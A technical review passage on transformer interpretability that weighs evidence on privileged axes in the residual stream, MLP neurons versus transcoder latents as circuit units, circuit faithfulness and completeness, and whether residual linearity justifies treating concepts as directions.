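The alternative is to rotate the stream first. In the example, this reduces the largest entry from 20 to about 4, so the steps are about five times finer. The weights can absorb the rotation, as in the 2021 argument. *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026), which describes a chip for machine translation, reports that rotation raised the signal-to-noise ratio of the 8-bit residual stream from about 24 to about 36 decibels, equivalent to roughly two extra bits. The rotation also turned the chip's output from garbage into a translation that matched the reference exactly.

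Zeroing six coordinates wrecks a model because it deletes whatever the model stores along those axes. Rotating them away does no harm, since the stored information is kept and spread over other coordinates. The model therefore depends on those directions, but they don't have to coincide with axes.

### Whether coordinates recur across models

Outliers involve a small share of the coordinates. De Varda and colleagues tested whether the coordinates as a whole have anything in common across models. They recorded residual activations for 627 sentences in 12 models from six families, including Mamba, which isn't a transformer. For every coordinate in one model, they found the coordinate in another whose activity was most strongly correlated with it, then measured the correlation on sentences they hadn't used for the matching. They had to search for matches because nothing in training makes coordinate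 500 of one model correspond to coordinate 500 of another. Adam works the same way if the coordinates are reordered or their signs are flipped, so the method counted negative correlations as matches too.

They then applied random rotations and matched again, much as *Network Dissection* had done with units and visual concepts. If the axes were arbitrary, the score would stay the same, but it fell from 0.27 to 0.25, with a drop in all 12 pairs of models. Two copies of Pythia-160M with different random seeds matched somewhat better, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their score by a similar amount. The researchers left out the first token of each text, whose huge activations had inflated the difference, and standardized every coordinate. The size of the outliers therefore shouldn't explain the result.

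The difference also grew during training, from an average of 0.003 across five sizes of Pythia, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, to 0.014. Most of the growth came after the first 30,000 of 143,000 steps. If the architecture alone caused the difference, it should have been present from the start.

### Whether coordinates carry meaning

De Varda and colleagues used the same procedure to compare coordinates with brain activity. They used brain scans of people reading the same sentences, and matched each small region of the brain's language network to a single coordinate. Rotation lowered the correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. These correlations are tiny, partly because brain scans are noisy, but the native axes did better than the rotated ones in all 12 models.

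They also tested linguistic features: the endings of invented words, the grammar of sentences, the categories of nouns, and people's ratings of the sensory and emotional qualities of words. Native coordinates tracked these features better than rotated coordinates did, by 0.02 to 0.05 on average. The advantage held in all 12 models for grammar but in only nine for emotional ratings.

They then trained a rotation to maximize the match. The rotated axes scored far higher than the native ones, and a single rotation scored between 0.58 and 0.78 on all the linguistic features. They concluded that the native axes are "partially canonical", neither arbitrary nor close to the best available.

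The large gap between the model's own coordinates and the best rotation mostly confirms that a good direction matches a feature better than the best single coordinate does. To match a labeled feature, a rotation only has to turn one of its axes towards the direction that a linear probe would find, and it has hundreds of axes for a couple of dozen features. The small advantage of the model's coordinates over a random rotation is the new finding, because the 2021 argument gives no reason to expect it.

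De Varda and colleagues suggest that the preference comes from the MLPs. Adam also separately adjusts each MLP output weight, which determines how much a neuron adds to a residual coordinate. A coordinate that receives most of its input from a few neurons may respond to the same things they do. And if similar neurons exist in other models, similar coordinates will too. De Varda and colleagues haven't tested this explanation.

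### A theory that predicts shared neurons

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, give a reason why neurons in particular should recur across networks. They compare two networks that solve the same task and suppose that affine maps turn one network's activations into the other's, both just before a ReLU and at the next layer. These maps can mix coordinates, but they cannot remove the kink in a ReLU neuron's output where its input crosses zero. Every kink that affects the next layer in one network must therefore appear in the other, which is possible only if the neurons correspond, up to order and scale.

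Let $d$ be the number of neurons in the layer and $m$ the smallest number that any network of this design needs there to solve the task. The share of neurons with a match is then at least

$$\frac{m}{d}.$$

If a task needs 3,000 working neurons in a layer of 4,000, at least 75 percent must match. Another theorem shows that if two networks without redundant neurons agree at the last layer, they must also agree at the earlier ones, for all but exceptional weights.

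The residual stream has no elementwise nonlinearity of its own. The theory therefore predicts that two transformers will share axes in their MLP neurons and that their attention heads will correspond as whole units, but that their residual streams will be related only by a general linear map. Yamins and Nayebi warn that anyone who looks for shared axes in the stream will miss the ones elsewhere in the model.

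The theorems need strong conditions, and the paper leaves open whether real networks meet them. Real networks probably don't come close, since only 1 to 5 percent of neurons in GPT-2 had a clear match in a model trained from another seed. Still, the theory explains why the MLP and the residual stream should differ in whether training gives them preferred coordinates.

### Evidence for random orientations

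Results in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) suggest that separately trained residual streams share only their geometry, which is rotated differently in each model. McCann took nine copies of Pythia-70M trained from different random seeds and fitted the rotation that best mapped one copy's residual activations onto another's. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed another's activations less accurately than guessing their average would, but after the rotation it explained 85 to 99 percent of their variance.

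McCann then measured how far the fitted rotations were from the identity matrix. The distance was 31.99, compared with 32.00 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. This can't settle whether the models share axes, because a random permutation of the coordinates would give about 31.97. The distance to the nearest permutation is more relevant, since it would be close to zero if two models had the same axes in a different order. It was 29.6, and McCann attributes even this slight improvement to the search, which will find a somewhat closer permutation for any matrix.

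Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 small. Oskin used the unembeddings to align two models that differed only in their seeds, then compared their frames, the sets of directions in which they represented concepts. The frames were 89.7 degrees apart on average, close to the 91.4 degrees expected for unrelated frames. Repeating the measurement within one model gave about 20 degrees.

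Oskin also inserted a fixed rotation halfway through the network and added a training penalty that kept the earlier layers' output away from the directions the unembedding reads. Thirteen different rotations, in 25 completed runs, gave models of about the same quality. They scored between 0.226 and 0.287 on predicting the last word of a passage, compared with 0.254 to 0.271 for ordinary models. Five of the rotations only reordered coordinates and flipped signs, which the surrounding weights can easily absorb, but the other eight mixed all the coordinates. In another experiment, Oskin chose a random set of axes in advance and rewarded the model for using them. Seven of eight runs succeeded, with perplexity rising only from 19.1 to 19.5.

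The comparisons leave out failed runs, and only five of nine ordinary models trained successfully. All the results come from one small architecture and one collection of text.

### How far the results agree

Oskin's experiments conflict less than they seem to with the idea that training partly favors certain axes. Aligning two models by their unembeddings discards their native coordinates, so the 90-degree result doesn't test whether training favors those coordinates. It shows that models can read out answers in the same way and still arrange their concepts differently. The imposed rotations show that a model can work without any particular axes, as Elhage and colleagues had already found. Without such rotations, training might still drift towards some axes.

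The theory of Yamins and Nayebi doesn't rule out such a drift either. It concerns what any solution to a task must have in common and leaves out the optimizer that finds the solution, so it doesn't cover any weak preference due to Adam.

The disagreement with McCann is harder to dismiss, because de Varda and colleagues also found their gap in pairs of Pythia models, including the 70M size. The two methods may differ in how well they detect small effects. McCann's comparison treats the rotation as a whole, and a single perfectly matched coordinate would reduce the distance to the nearest renumbering by only about 0.03, as much as the distance varied from case to case. A slight preference spread over many coordinates would be just as hard to detect. De Varda and colleagues averaged many separate matches, which makes small effects easier to detect.

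Their own results support this, since random axes score more than 90 percent as high as the native axes in matching models to one another. The large outliers are well established and probably due to Adam. Coordinates do recur across models and carry meaning, but both effects are weak, and treating residual coordinates as arbitrary would usually lose little.

### Directions that content singles out

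A direction can be special without lying along an axis. The unembedding has one vector for each token, and these vectors keep their role under any rotation of the model. They don't form a set of axes, because Oskin's models have 50,257 of them in a stream of 768 dimensions.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) proposes that the stream is organized around one of these vectors at a time, the one for the token the model currently predicts. This *prediction direction* changes with the text, unlike an outlier coordinate. In 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, it lay about 84 to 87 degrees from the directions in which activations varied most between prompts. Most of the variation therefore has little direct effect on the predicted token's score.

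Guda removed the prediction direction from the activations, found the few remaining directions with the most variance, and scrambled the model's activity along them while it generated text. The text usually changed at the first or second token. When a random set of up to 12 directions was scrambled instead, the text took about 23 tokens to change. This shows that the high-variance directions matter, but it is weaker evidence for the prediction direction, which the intervention did not alter.

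Oskin tested the unembedding's directions more directly. Attention layers mostly write at large angles to the model's final answer, and Oskin suspected that this protects the answer, because a head that averaged values containing next-token predictions would blur predictions for different positions in the text. Rotating the value vectors 10 degrees towards the directions that the unembedding reads raised the loss 64 times as much as rotating them 10 degrees in a random direction. When each position kept its own value, without averaging, the two rotations did almost equal damage.

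## Whether MLP neurons match learned features as units of circuits

The architecture gives no special role to residual coordinates. It does give one to the axes of MLP neurons, but most researchers stopped using those too. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda argued for transcoders on the grounds that interpretable features usually combine a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so an explanation built from neurons would be too big to follow. In 2026, several groups built such explanations and found that some behaviors required very few neurons. Earlier studies may therefore have measured neurons badly, and neurons may be better units than researchers had thought.

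### Faithfulness and completeness

A *circuit* is a small part of a model's computation that accounts for a particular behavior. Its nodes are units such as neurons or dictionary latents, and its edges are the effects of earlier units on later ones. Arora and colleagues test a circuit by fixing every unit outside it at that unit's average activation, so that only the circuit still responds to the input. Then they fix the units inside the circuit instead.

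Suppose the behavior is choosing "are" over "is", and let $m$ be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Write $m(M)$ for the intact model, $m(\varnothing)$ for the model with all the candidate units fixed, $m(C)$ for the model with only the circuit active, and $m(\bar{C})$ for the model with everything active except the circuit. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

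If the intact model scores 5, the fully fixed model 1, the circuit alone 4.6 and the rest of the model 1.4, faithfulness is $3.6/4 = 0.9$ and completeness is $0.4/4 = 0.1$. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0.

The second measure, completeness, detects backup neurons that a circuit leaves out. Suppose two neurons both signal "plural" and the later layers need only one of them. A circuit that contains just one of the two is perfectly faithful. But if that neuron is held fixed, the other still produces the right verb, so completeness is 1, which means the circuit has left something out.

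### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. They used four sentence templates, ranging from "The parents" (next word "are") to "The athlete that the managers" (next word "like"). They paired each sentence with one in which the verb's subject changed from singular to plural or the reverse. They ranked units on 300 pairs per template, kept the highest-ranked ones and tested the circuit these formed on 40 new pairs.

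Their first ranking used *integrated gradients*, which Damai Dai and colleagues had applied to facts in BERT, but started from each unit's activation in the partner sentence instead of zero. With this ranking, circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP outputs.

This result bears on the 2021 distinction. Earlier studies that compared "neurons" with learned features had usually used the entries of the MLP layer's output, after $W_{\text{out}}$. Those are residual coordinates, which Elhage and colleagues had classified as arbitrary. The MLP activations come before $W_{\text{out}}$, where the axes matter. Suppose a circuit needs one neuron whose write vector points in a random direction among the stream's 4,096 dimensions. That neuron is a single node when the circuit is described by activations, but describing it by outputs takes about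 1,800 coordinates to retain 90 percent of the write vector's squared length. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the gap is so large because the activations have a privileged basis, and this seems the most natural explanation.

With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE latents. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap with another ranking method, *RelP*. It computes gradients while holding the attention weights, the normalization factors and the sigmoid part of each gate at their values from the actual run, so these nonlinear steps act as fixed multipliers. A gated neuron also multiplies two numbers. If they are 2 and 3, weighting each by its gradient gives 6 twice, for a total of 12 when the product is only 6, so RelP halves both contributions. RelP needs one backward pass through the model, while integrated gradients took ten.

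With RelP, about 200 of the more than 450,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four templates. RelP only slightly improved the circuits made of SAE latents for MLP outputs and did not improve those made of residual stream latents. The tests used the original model, so RelP's simplifications affect which neurons it picks but not how those neurons are scored. Arora and colleagues report similar results for two Gemma 2 models.

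Agreement is a narrow task, however. The model chooses between two forms of a verb in sentences that follow fixed templates, and the answer depends only on whether one noun is singular or plural. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues had also found neurons for number in Pythia-1B, so neurons may be unusually good units for this behavior. The connections between the neurons are also much less sparse than the neurons themselves. Starting from 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 0.8, which is too many for a person to follow in a diagram.

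### From Dallas to Austin

For a harder case, Arora and colleagues used the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Anthropic's researchers had studied with an attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, and MLP neurons instead of a cross-layer transcoder. They found 257 neurons with RelP, chose 23 of them by hand because their automatic descriptions seemed meaningful, and sorted those 23 into the same six groups as the earlier graph: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

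They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant to see whether the answer changed as expected from the group's label. It did for every group except "state". For instance, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. They also changed the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron on all 50 questions in their collection. On most questions, this alone switched the model's first choice from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

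The same intermediate steps appeared in another model with another kind of unit, but some of the neurons fit their labels only loosely. Of the two "Dallas" neurons, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, and one of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words ending in "un". The selection also leaves out 234 neurons that RelP had ranked as important. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

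### The comparison in the 2025 circuit-tracing paper

*Circuit Tracing*, the 2025 paper in which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced attribution graphs, compared neurons with transcoders, and neurons did worse. Arora and colleagues object that this was the wrong comparison. Ameisen and colleagues chose neurons by how active they were, but a less active neuron may affect the answer more than a very active one. They also didn't report results from keeping the tracing method the same and replacing only the transcoder latents with neurons.

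Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the 2025 comparison on Gemma 3 4B. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer, then measured how much of the variance in the layer's output those neurons failed to explain and how far the model's predictions moved. They measured the change in predictions with the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Neurons did badly on both measures. Their unexplained variance was above 100 percent, so they approximated the layer's output worse than a constant guess of its average would.

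But the second result changed with a small correction, a matrix that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained to adjust the output of the remaining neurons. The KL divergence then fell below that of the transcoders, although the transcoders still reconstructed the layer's output much better. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that part of what a transcoder reconstructs does not affect what the model does.

That may be right, but the comparison favors the neurons in one respect. The matrix was trained both to reconstruct the layer's output and to keep the model's predictions the same, whereas transcoders are normally trained only to reconstruct the output. Transcoders fine-tuned to preserve predictions might also have done better. The matrix also changes the direction that each neuron writes to the stream, so the corrected units are not quite the model's own neurons.

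### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski also noticed that graphs built from neurons and from transcoder latents often had matching nodes. To compare the two kinds of unit systematically, they first had to give each gated neuron a single read vector instead of two. When the gate is wide open, $\text{Swish}(z)$ is close to $z$, so the neuron's activation is roughly the product of two dot products. For a gate vector $w_g$ and a second read vector $w_u$, that product is

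$$(w_g \cdot x)(w_u \cdot x) = \tfrac{1}{4}\Big[\big((w_u + w_g)\cdot x\big)^2 - \big((w_u - w_g)\cdot x\big)^2\Big].$$

The activation is therefore strongly positive when the input lies along the sum of the two vectors and strongly negative when it lies along their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative, much as Cammarata does with poles.

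They call a transcoder latent a *neuron feature* if its read and write vectors each have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding vectors of the same neuron. Two random vectors in Gemma 3 4B's residual stream would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so such matches don't happen by chance.

In 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features were a minority of the dictionary but accounted for over half of all latent activity in late layers. They were rare in early layers. In late layers of the Gemma 3 family, their share of the activity rose from 58 percent in the 1-billion-parameter model to 83 percent in the 27-billion-parameter model. The transcoders all had the same width, so larger models had more neurons per latent, which explains some of the rise in the number of matches. In attribution graphs for all but one of the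 transcoders, neuron features made up at least 40 percent of the nodes in the last third of the layers.

These latents aren't exact copies of neurons. A typical neuron feature in Gemma 3 4B was active only about a third as often as its neuron, in a subset of the same contexts. The transcoder may therefore be separating a neuron's main use from other text that activates the neuron more weakly.

The next test compared how well different latents reproduce what the MLP computes. It used the *Jacobian*, a table of how much a slight change in each entry of a given input would change each entry of the output. The Jacobian of one Gemma transcoder had a cosine of about 0.3 with the Jacobian of the layer it imitated. The neuron features alone reached the same 0.3, while all the other latents together reached 0.05. So the transcoder matches the layer's Jacobian only loosely, and nearly all of the agreement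 comes from latents that resemble neurons.

When Shabalin and Piotrowski changed the random seed, 9,800 latents recurred in the dictionary of 32,000, and 7,600 of them were neuron features. In the largest dictionary, which had a million latents, 22,000 recurred, but only 10,500 were neuron features. The other recurring latents, more than 11,000, did not resemble any single neuron, which weakens the claim that transcoders find nothing stable apart from neurons.

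The instability of the remaining latents may come from the training as much as from the MLP. In TopK transcoders, the read vectors of latents that weren't neuron features had a median cosine of 0.48 with their random starting values, so many had hardly moved. Two runs with different random starts will disagree if their latents barely move. In a JumpReLU transcoder, by contrast, most of the latents that were ever active moved far from their starting values. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the latents at neuron directions instead, 92 percent stayed close to a neuron, and the transcoder reconstructed the layer equally well. Apparently many different dictionaries satisfy the training objective, including one made of near-copies of neurons.

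Two earlier case studies look much the same whether the units are neurons or learned features. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder latents that match Feucht and colleagues' 28 addition neurons, and removing the latents' contributions lowered accuracy on addition from 94 to 31 percent. Anthropic's researchers had described latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track the position within a line of text and help determine where the model breaks the line. In Gemma 3 4B, seven of eight such latents followed the activity of a single neuron.

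### Where transcoders do better

Transcoders are clearly better than MLP neurons at representing specific two-word phrases. For each of 1,500 phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the transcoder latent and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the passage that activated each one most strongly. The latent's passage contained the phrase 76 percent of the time, while the neuron's almost never did.

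The neurons nevertheless scored very well on the usual measure. Between a passage with the phrase and one without it, the chosen neuron was more active on the passage with the phrase 98.8 percent of the time. A neuron can achieve this score by responding somewhat to the phrase and much more strongly to something rarer. This is a reason to distrust another result from the same kind of test, that neurons did at least as well as transcoders on 113 classification tasks. Neurons in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, matched the phrase in 20 percent of cases, possibly because such models have many more neurons.

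Transcoder latents also remain more interpretable than neurons at weaker activations. Neurons and latents were about equally easy to recognize from examples of their strongest activations, but scores for neurons fell noticeably further when the examples came from the whole range of activations. Researchers building the SoLU models ran into the same problem with strong activations in 2022, and the recent evidence for neurons doesn't resolve their concern.

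When Gemma 3 4B translates "red" from Russian, no neuron in layer 22 is dedicated to the color, and the three that are active each have several uses. But the transcoder has latents that respond only to red, each combining two to four neurons. A neuron's activations that coincide with such a latent form a distinct cluster, which suggests that the latent picks out something real. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard this as preliminary evidence that neurons can be genuinely polysemantic and that transcoders can separate their uses.

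### Groups of neurons that act together

If red takes three neurons and choosing a verb takes 200, the useful unit might be a group of neurons. Shilov and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups that recur across text, without deciding in advance what the groups should do. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated how much every MLP neuron influenced the next token and recorded the five most influential neurons in each layer. They linked neurons that appeared together on these lists much more often than their individual frequencies would predict, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting graph into *communities*.

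A community "explains" the contribution of a set of layers to a prediction if it passes three tests on new prompts. Switching the community off in those layers must change the prediction substantially. Switching off the layers' other MLP neurons must leave it almost unchanged. And switching off the layers' neurons altogether must also change it, since otherwise there would be nothing to explain. (In the last two tests, a few neurons that are influential on a large share of prompts stay on.)

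The six neurons that favor words starting with a vowel after "an" passed easily. They are in six different layers, which have 86,016 neurons in total. On random prompts ending in "an", removing the six changed the prediction by a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons barely changed it. For example, after "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction was "essential", and without the six neurons it was "crucial". Removing everything in those MLP layers except the six and four always-on neurons gave a divergence of only 0.053.

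With all six removed and only the always-on neurons left in those layers, the KL divergence averaged 4.56. Restoring the strongest of the six, in layer 14, reduced it to 0.68, and adding one neuron from layer 5 reduced it to 0.07. The other five can compensate when only the layer-14 neuron is removed. Some communities lack such backups: in one that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

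Communities of at most 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 percent of held-out prompts, of four or more layers on 8.7 percent, and of twelve or more on 3.3 percent. Even on those prompts, the explanation covers only the MLPs in the chosen layers, while the attention heads and the other layers run as usual.

When thousands of communities are tested on many combinations of layers, some could pass by luck. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that such results are a general problem in interpretability research. Their title refers to a study in which a brain scanner seemed to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people, because the standard analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons. Shilov and colleagues checked for such luck by randomly swapping neurons between communities within each layer.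 In a smaller run, the shuffled communities covered 2.9 percent of prompts, compared with 9.9 percent for the real ones. The real communities therefore do much better than chance, but luck could still account for a fair part of the headline figure.

The behaviors they cover are also mostly routine. A language model sorted the communities by what they did. Common phrases like "each other" made up 42 percent, and the suppression of particular words another 20 percent. Retrieval and computation accounted for under 4 percent. Grammar accounted for only 3 percent of the communities but 15 percent of the prompts that the sorted communities explained, so the agreement task belongs to a small class of behaviors that comes up often. Shilov and colleagues speculate that a model devotes small groups of neurons to frequent tasks that need exact answers. They note that their method finds frequent behaviors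 more easily and misses any mechanism spread over several token positions. Neurons may therefore explain more than the low coverage found so far.

### Judging a neuron by its place in the circuit

Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire approached the same problem one neuron at a time, in the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of its expert neurons' activations on each pass raised its loss by only 2.9 percent. They conclude that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is in roughly the top or bottom 3 percent of its range. If so, it matters less that weak activations are hard to interpret. But Bushnaq's objection to SAEs applies here too, because a small rise in loss can undo much of a model's training.

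They also classified each neuron's uses in a new way, by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouping similar cases into *modes*. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with nearly all of the causal effect. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tracing these connections seems a better way to count a neuron's uses than looking for a common theme in the passages that activate it most, because the result depends on how the model uses the neuron, not on whether a person sees a connection.

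AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could predict with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would be active on a passage. The descriptions could also be used to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. When a model simulated a neuron's strong activations from its description, the simulation undid 73 percent of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

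The 95 percent figure comes from an easy comparison, because the passages that shouldn't activate the neuron were random text. The description "Colorado" is enough to distinguish a passage about Denver from most of the internet. Passages about Utah, or Spanish passages about the color red, would be a harder test. Jing Huang and colleagues had tested GPT-4's explanations more strictly in 2023.

Neurons may also be useful without a full circuit. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons selected without labeled examples detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. Adding these neurons' write vectors to the residual stream steered models about as well as trained methods did. In Part 1, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly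 the same meaning across most of the model. This makes it more plausible that a neuron can have the same label throughout a circuit, however many layers separate it from the neurons that read its output.

### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can be faithful and complete yet reveal little about how a model performs a task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) propose two further requirements. A circuit should be *consistent*, meaning that mostly the same units appear for different examples of the task. It should also be *specific*, meaning that removing it harms that task more than removing another task's circuit would.

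The experiments covered six tasks in five models, including addition, logic problems and science questions. Each task had 1,000 examples, and the top 10 percent of units for each example formed that example's circuit. The task's circuit was the set of units that appeared in at least half of these circuits. The experiments used this method on MLP neurons and on much larger units, namely entire attention heads and MLP layers.

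| Units | Ranking method | Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost when removing the task's own circuit instead of another's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

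The same attention heads and MLP layers recur across examples of a task, but mainly because nearly every task needs them. Neuron circuits are specific to their tasks, though each example uses largely different neurons. Removing the few neurons that do recur usually hurt performance more than removing the same number of random neurons. But in one task, much like the sentence about Alice, Bob and the snack, removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

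The low consistency partly reflects the size of the circuits, so it is weaker evidence against the neuron view than it seems. The top 10 percent of these models' neurons amounts to about 23,000 to 35,000 per example. Even the smallest setting, 1 percent, keeps more than 2,000, over ten times as many as Arora and colleagues needed for agreement. Most of these neurons may contribute very little, and there's no reason to expect such neurons to be the same from one example to the next. The six "an" neurons, by contrast, work across thousands of unrelated sentences.

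In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani found that circuits of SAE latents were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent. They call this evidence preliminary, but it weakens the hope that an SAE would recover one stable set of units for each task.

Arora and colleagues also found that integrated gradients and RelP often select different neurons. Of the neurons that either method selected for a task, only 16 percent were selected by both. Their results show that changing the method can greatly improve neuron circuits, so poor results with one method don't prove that neurons are poor units. But if two methods find different circuits, a good score for one circuit doesn't establish that it is *the* mechanism.

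### What would settle the question

Supporters of neurons would have to repeat the agreement result on behaviors they hadn't selected for simplicity, including reasoning across several token positions. They would also have to include the weak activations, or show on demanding tasks that the model doesn't need them. A good control would be to rotate the MLP activations at random and search for circuits again, using the rotated axes as units. If those circuits were just as small, the original result would not be evidence that the neurons' own axes are special. Méloux and colleagues note that many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, so the same search should also fail on an untrained model.

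Supporters of dictionaries would have to focus on the latents that don't resemble neurons and show that they recur across training runs, change the model's behavior as their descriptions predict, and do so better than the few neurons they most resemble. The latents for red come closest to meeting these criteria so far. If each of them turns out to be a stable combination of two to four neurons, it will closely resemble one of Shilov and colleagues' communities. The remaining disagreement would mostly be about whether to find such groups by training a dictionary or by tracing which neurons the model uses together.

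## Whether the architecture justifies treating concepts as lines

In 2021 Elhage and colleagues called the residual stream "deeply linear" because layers read from it and write to it with matrix multiplications. Many researchers have since taken this as support for the broader claim that concepts should correspond to directions in the stream. If they do, a probe should be able to find a concept's direction, and adding that direction to the stream, a technique called *steering*, should make the model behave as if the concept were present. John Hewitt, who co-designed the structural probe for BERT, argues in the blog post *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that the architecture does not guarantee that concepts correspond to directions.

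### Adding a vector halfway through

Hewitt asks what the stream is supposed to be linear with respect to. After block $\ell$, it is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far:

$$x^{(\ell)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{i=1}^{\ell} \big(a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}\big).$$

If these terms are the columns of a matrix $\mathcal{H}$, then $x^{(\ell)} = \mathcal{H}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The stream is certainly linear in that sense. But suppose someone steers the model by adding a vector $v$ after block $q$. For the linearity to be useful, the later stream would have to be $\mathcal{H}\mathbf{1} + v$, or at least $\mathcal{H}\mathbf{1} + f(v)$ for some simple function $f$. It is actually

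$$x'^{(\ell)} = x^{(\ell)} + v + \sum_{i=q+1}^{\ell} \big(\Delta a^{(i)} + \Delta m^{(i)}\big),$$

where $\Delta a^{(i)}$ and $\Delta m^{(i)}$ are the changes in the later layers' outputs. Those changes depend on activation functions, normalization and attention weights, and so on everything else in the stream.

Doubling a vector added to the residual stream doesn't always double its effect after an MLP, even when the MLP has only one ReLU neuron. Suppose the neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ and adds that value times $(0, 2)$ to the stream, which starts at $(0.5, 0)$. Adding $(0.5, 0)$ changes the stream after the MLP by $(0.5, 0)$, since the neuron stays off. Adding $(1, 0)$ changes it by $(1, 1)$, and adding $(2, 0)$ changes it by $(2, 3)$. The effect also depends on where the stream starts.

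Hewitt also points out that a network without residual connections is linear in the same weak sense. Its current activations are a weighted sum of all the layers' outputs so far, with a weight of one for the latest layer and zero for the rest. That is not a reason to expect steering to work.

The comparison is fair, but residual connections keep $v$ itself in the stream at block $\ell$ in the equation above, where any later layer can read it directly. Without them, later layers would receive $v$ only in whatever form the next layer passed on. Hewitt accepts that the additive updates are interesting and objects only to treating them as a guarantee.

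### Why training might favor directions anyway

The best reply to Hewitt is that a direction takes less computation to read. If "plural" is a direction, every later neuron and attention head can read it with one dot product. If the model stored it in a form that no dot product could recover, each layer that needed it would first have to use neurons to decode it. Because many layers read the same stream, training should tend to favor the form that all of them can use without decoding.

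Hewitt anticipates part of this reply and answers that a linear first step doesn't make an MLP linear. That is true, but the argument needs only the first step to be linear. Hewitt also argues that layers don't write linearly, but this depends partly on the model. His formula normalizes the MLP's output. In a model that normalizes only a layer's input, the MLP's output is exactly a weighted sum of its neurons' write vectors, though the weights still depend nonlinearly on the input.

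The reply also has some theoretical support. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) used a simplified model of language in which hidden binary concepts determine the text. They found that next-token prediction and the bias of gradient descent together promote linear representations. Hewitt himself thinks residual connections very likely make it easier to learn functions for which additive interventions sort of work. The remaining disagreement is about the burden of proof, since he wants each method judged by its results, not by appeal to the architecture.

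Features can be directions and still be hard to read. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates the claim that an activation is a sum of feature directions from the claim that a linear function can recover each feature's strength. In the earlier example with three directions in a plane, the dot products gave the wrong strengths when two features were active. The paper shows that a model can satisfy both claims and still store a number of features that grows exponentially with the dimension of its activation vectors, so linear reading doesn't have to reduce capacity much.

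### Linear maps for one input at a time

A different line of work seems at first to contradict Hewitt. Golden, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, turned whole transformers into linear maps that reproduce their output with a relative error below $10^{-13}$. Like RelP, the method treats the nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers, with their values taken from one particular text. At $z = 2$, for example, Swish multiplies its input by 0.88, and Golden freezes that factor. What remains is a matrix $J_i$ for each input token:

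$$y = \sum_i J_i(x)\, x_i.$$

This worked for models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families with up to 14 billion parameters. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the matrices' main output directions in Llama 3.2 3B corresponded to plausible next words such as "most" and "first".

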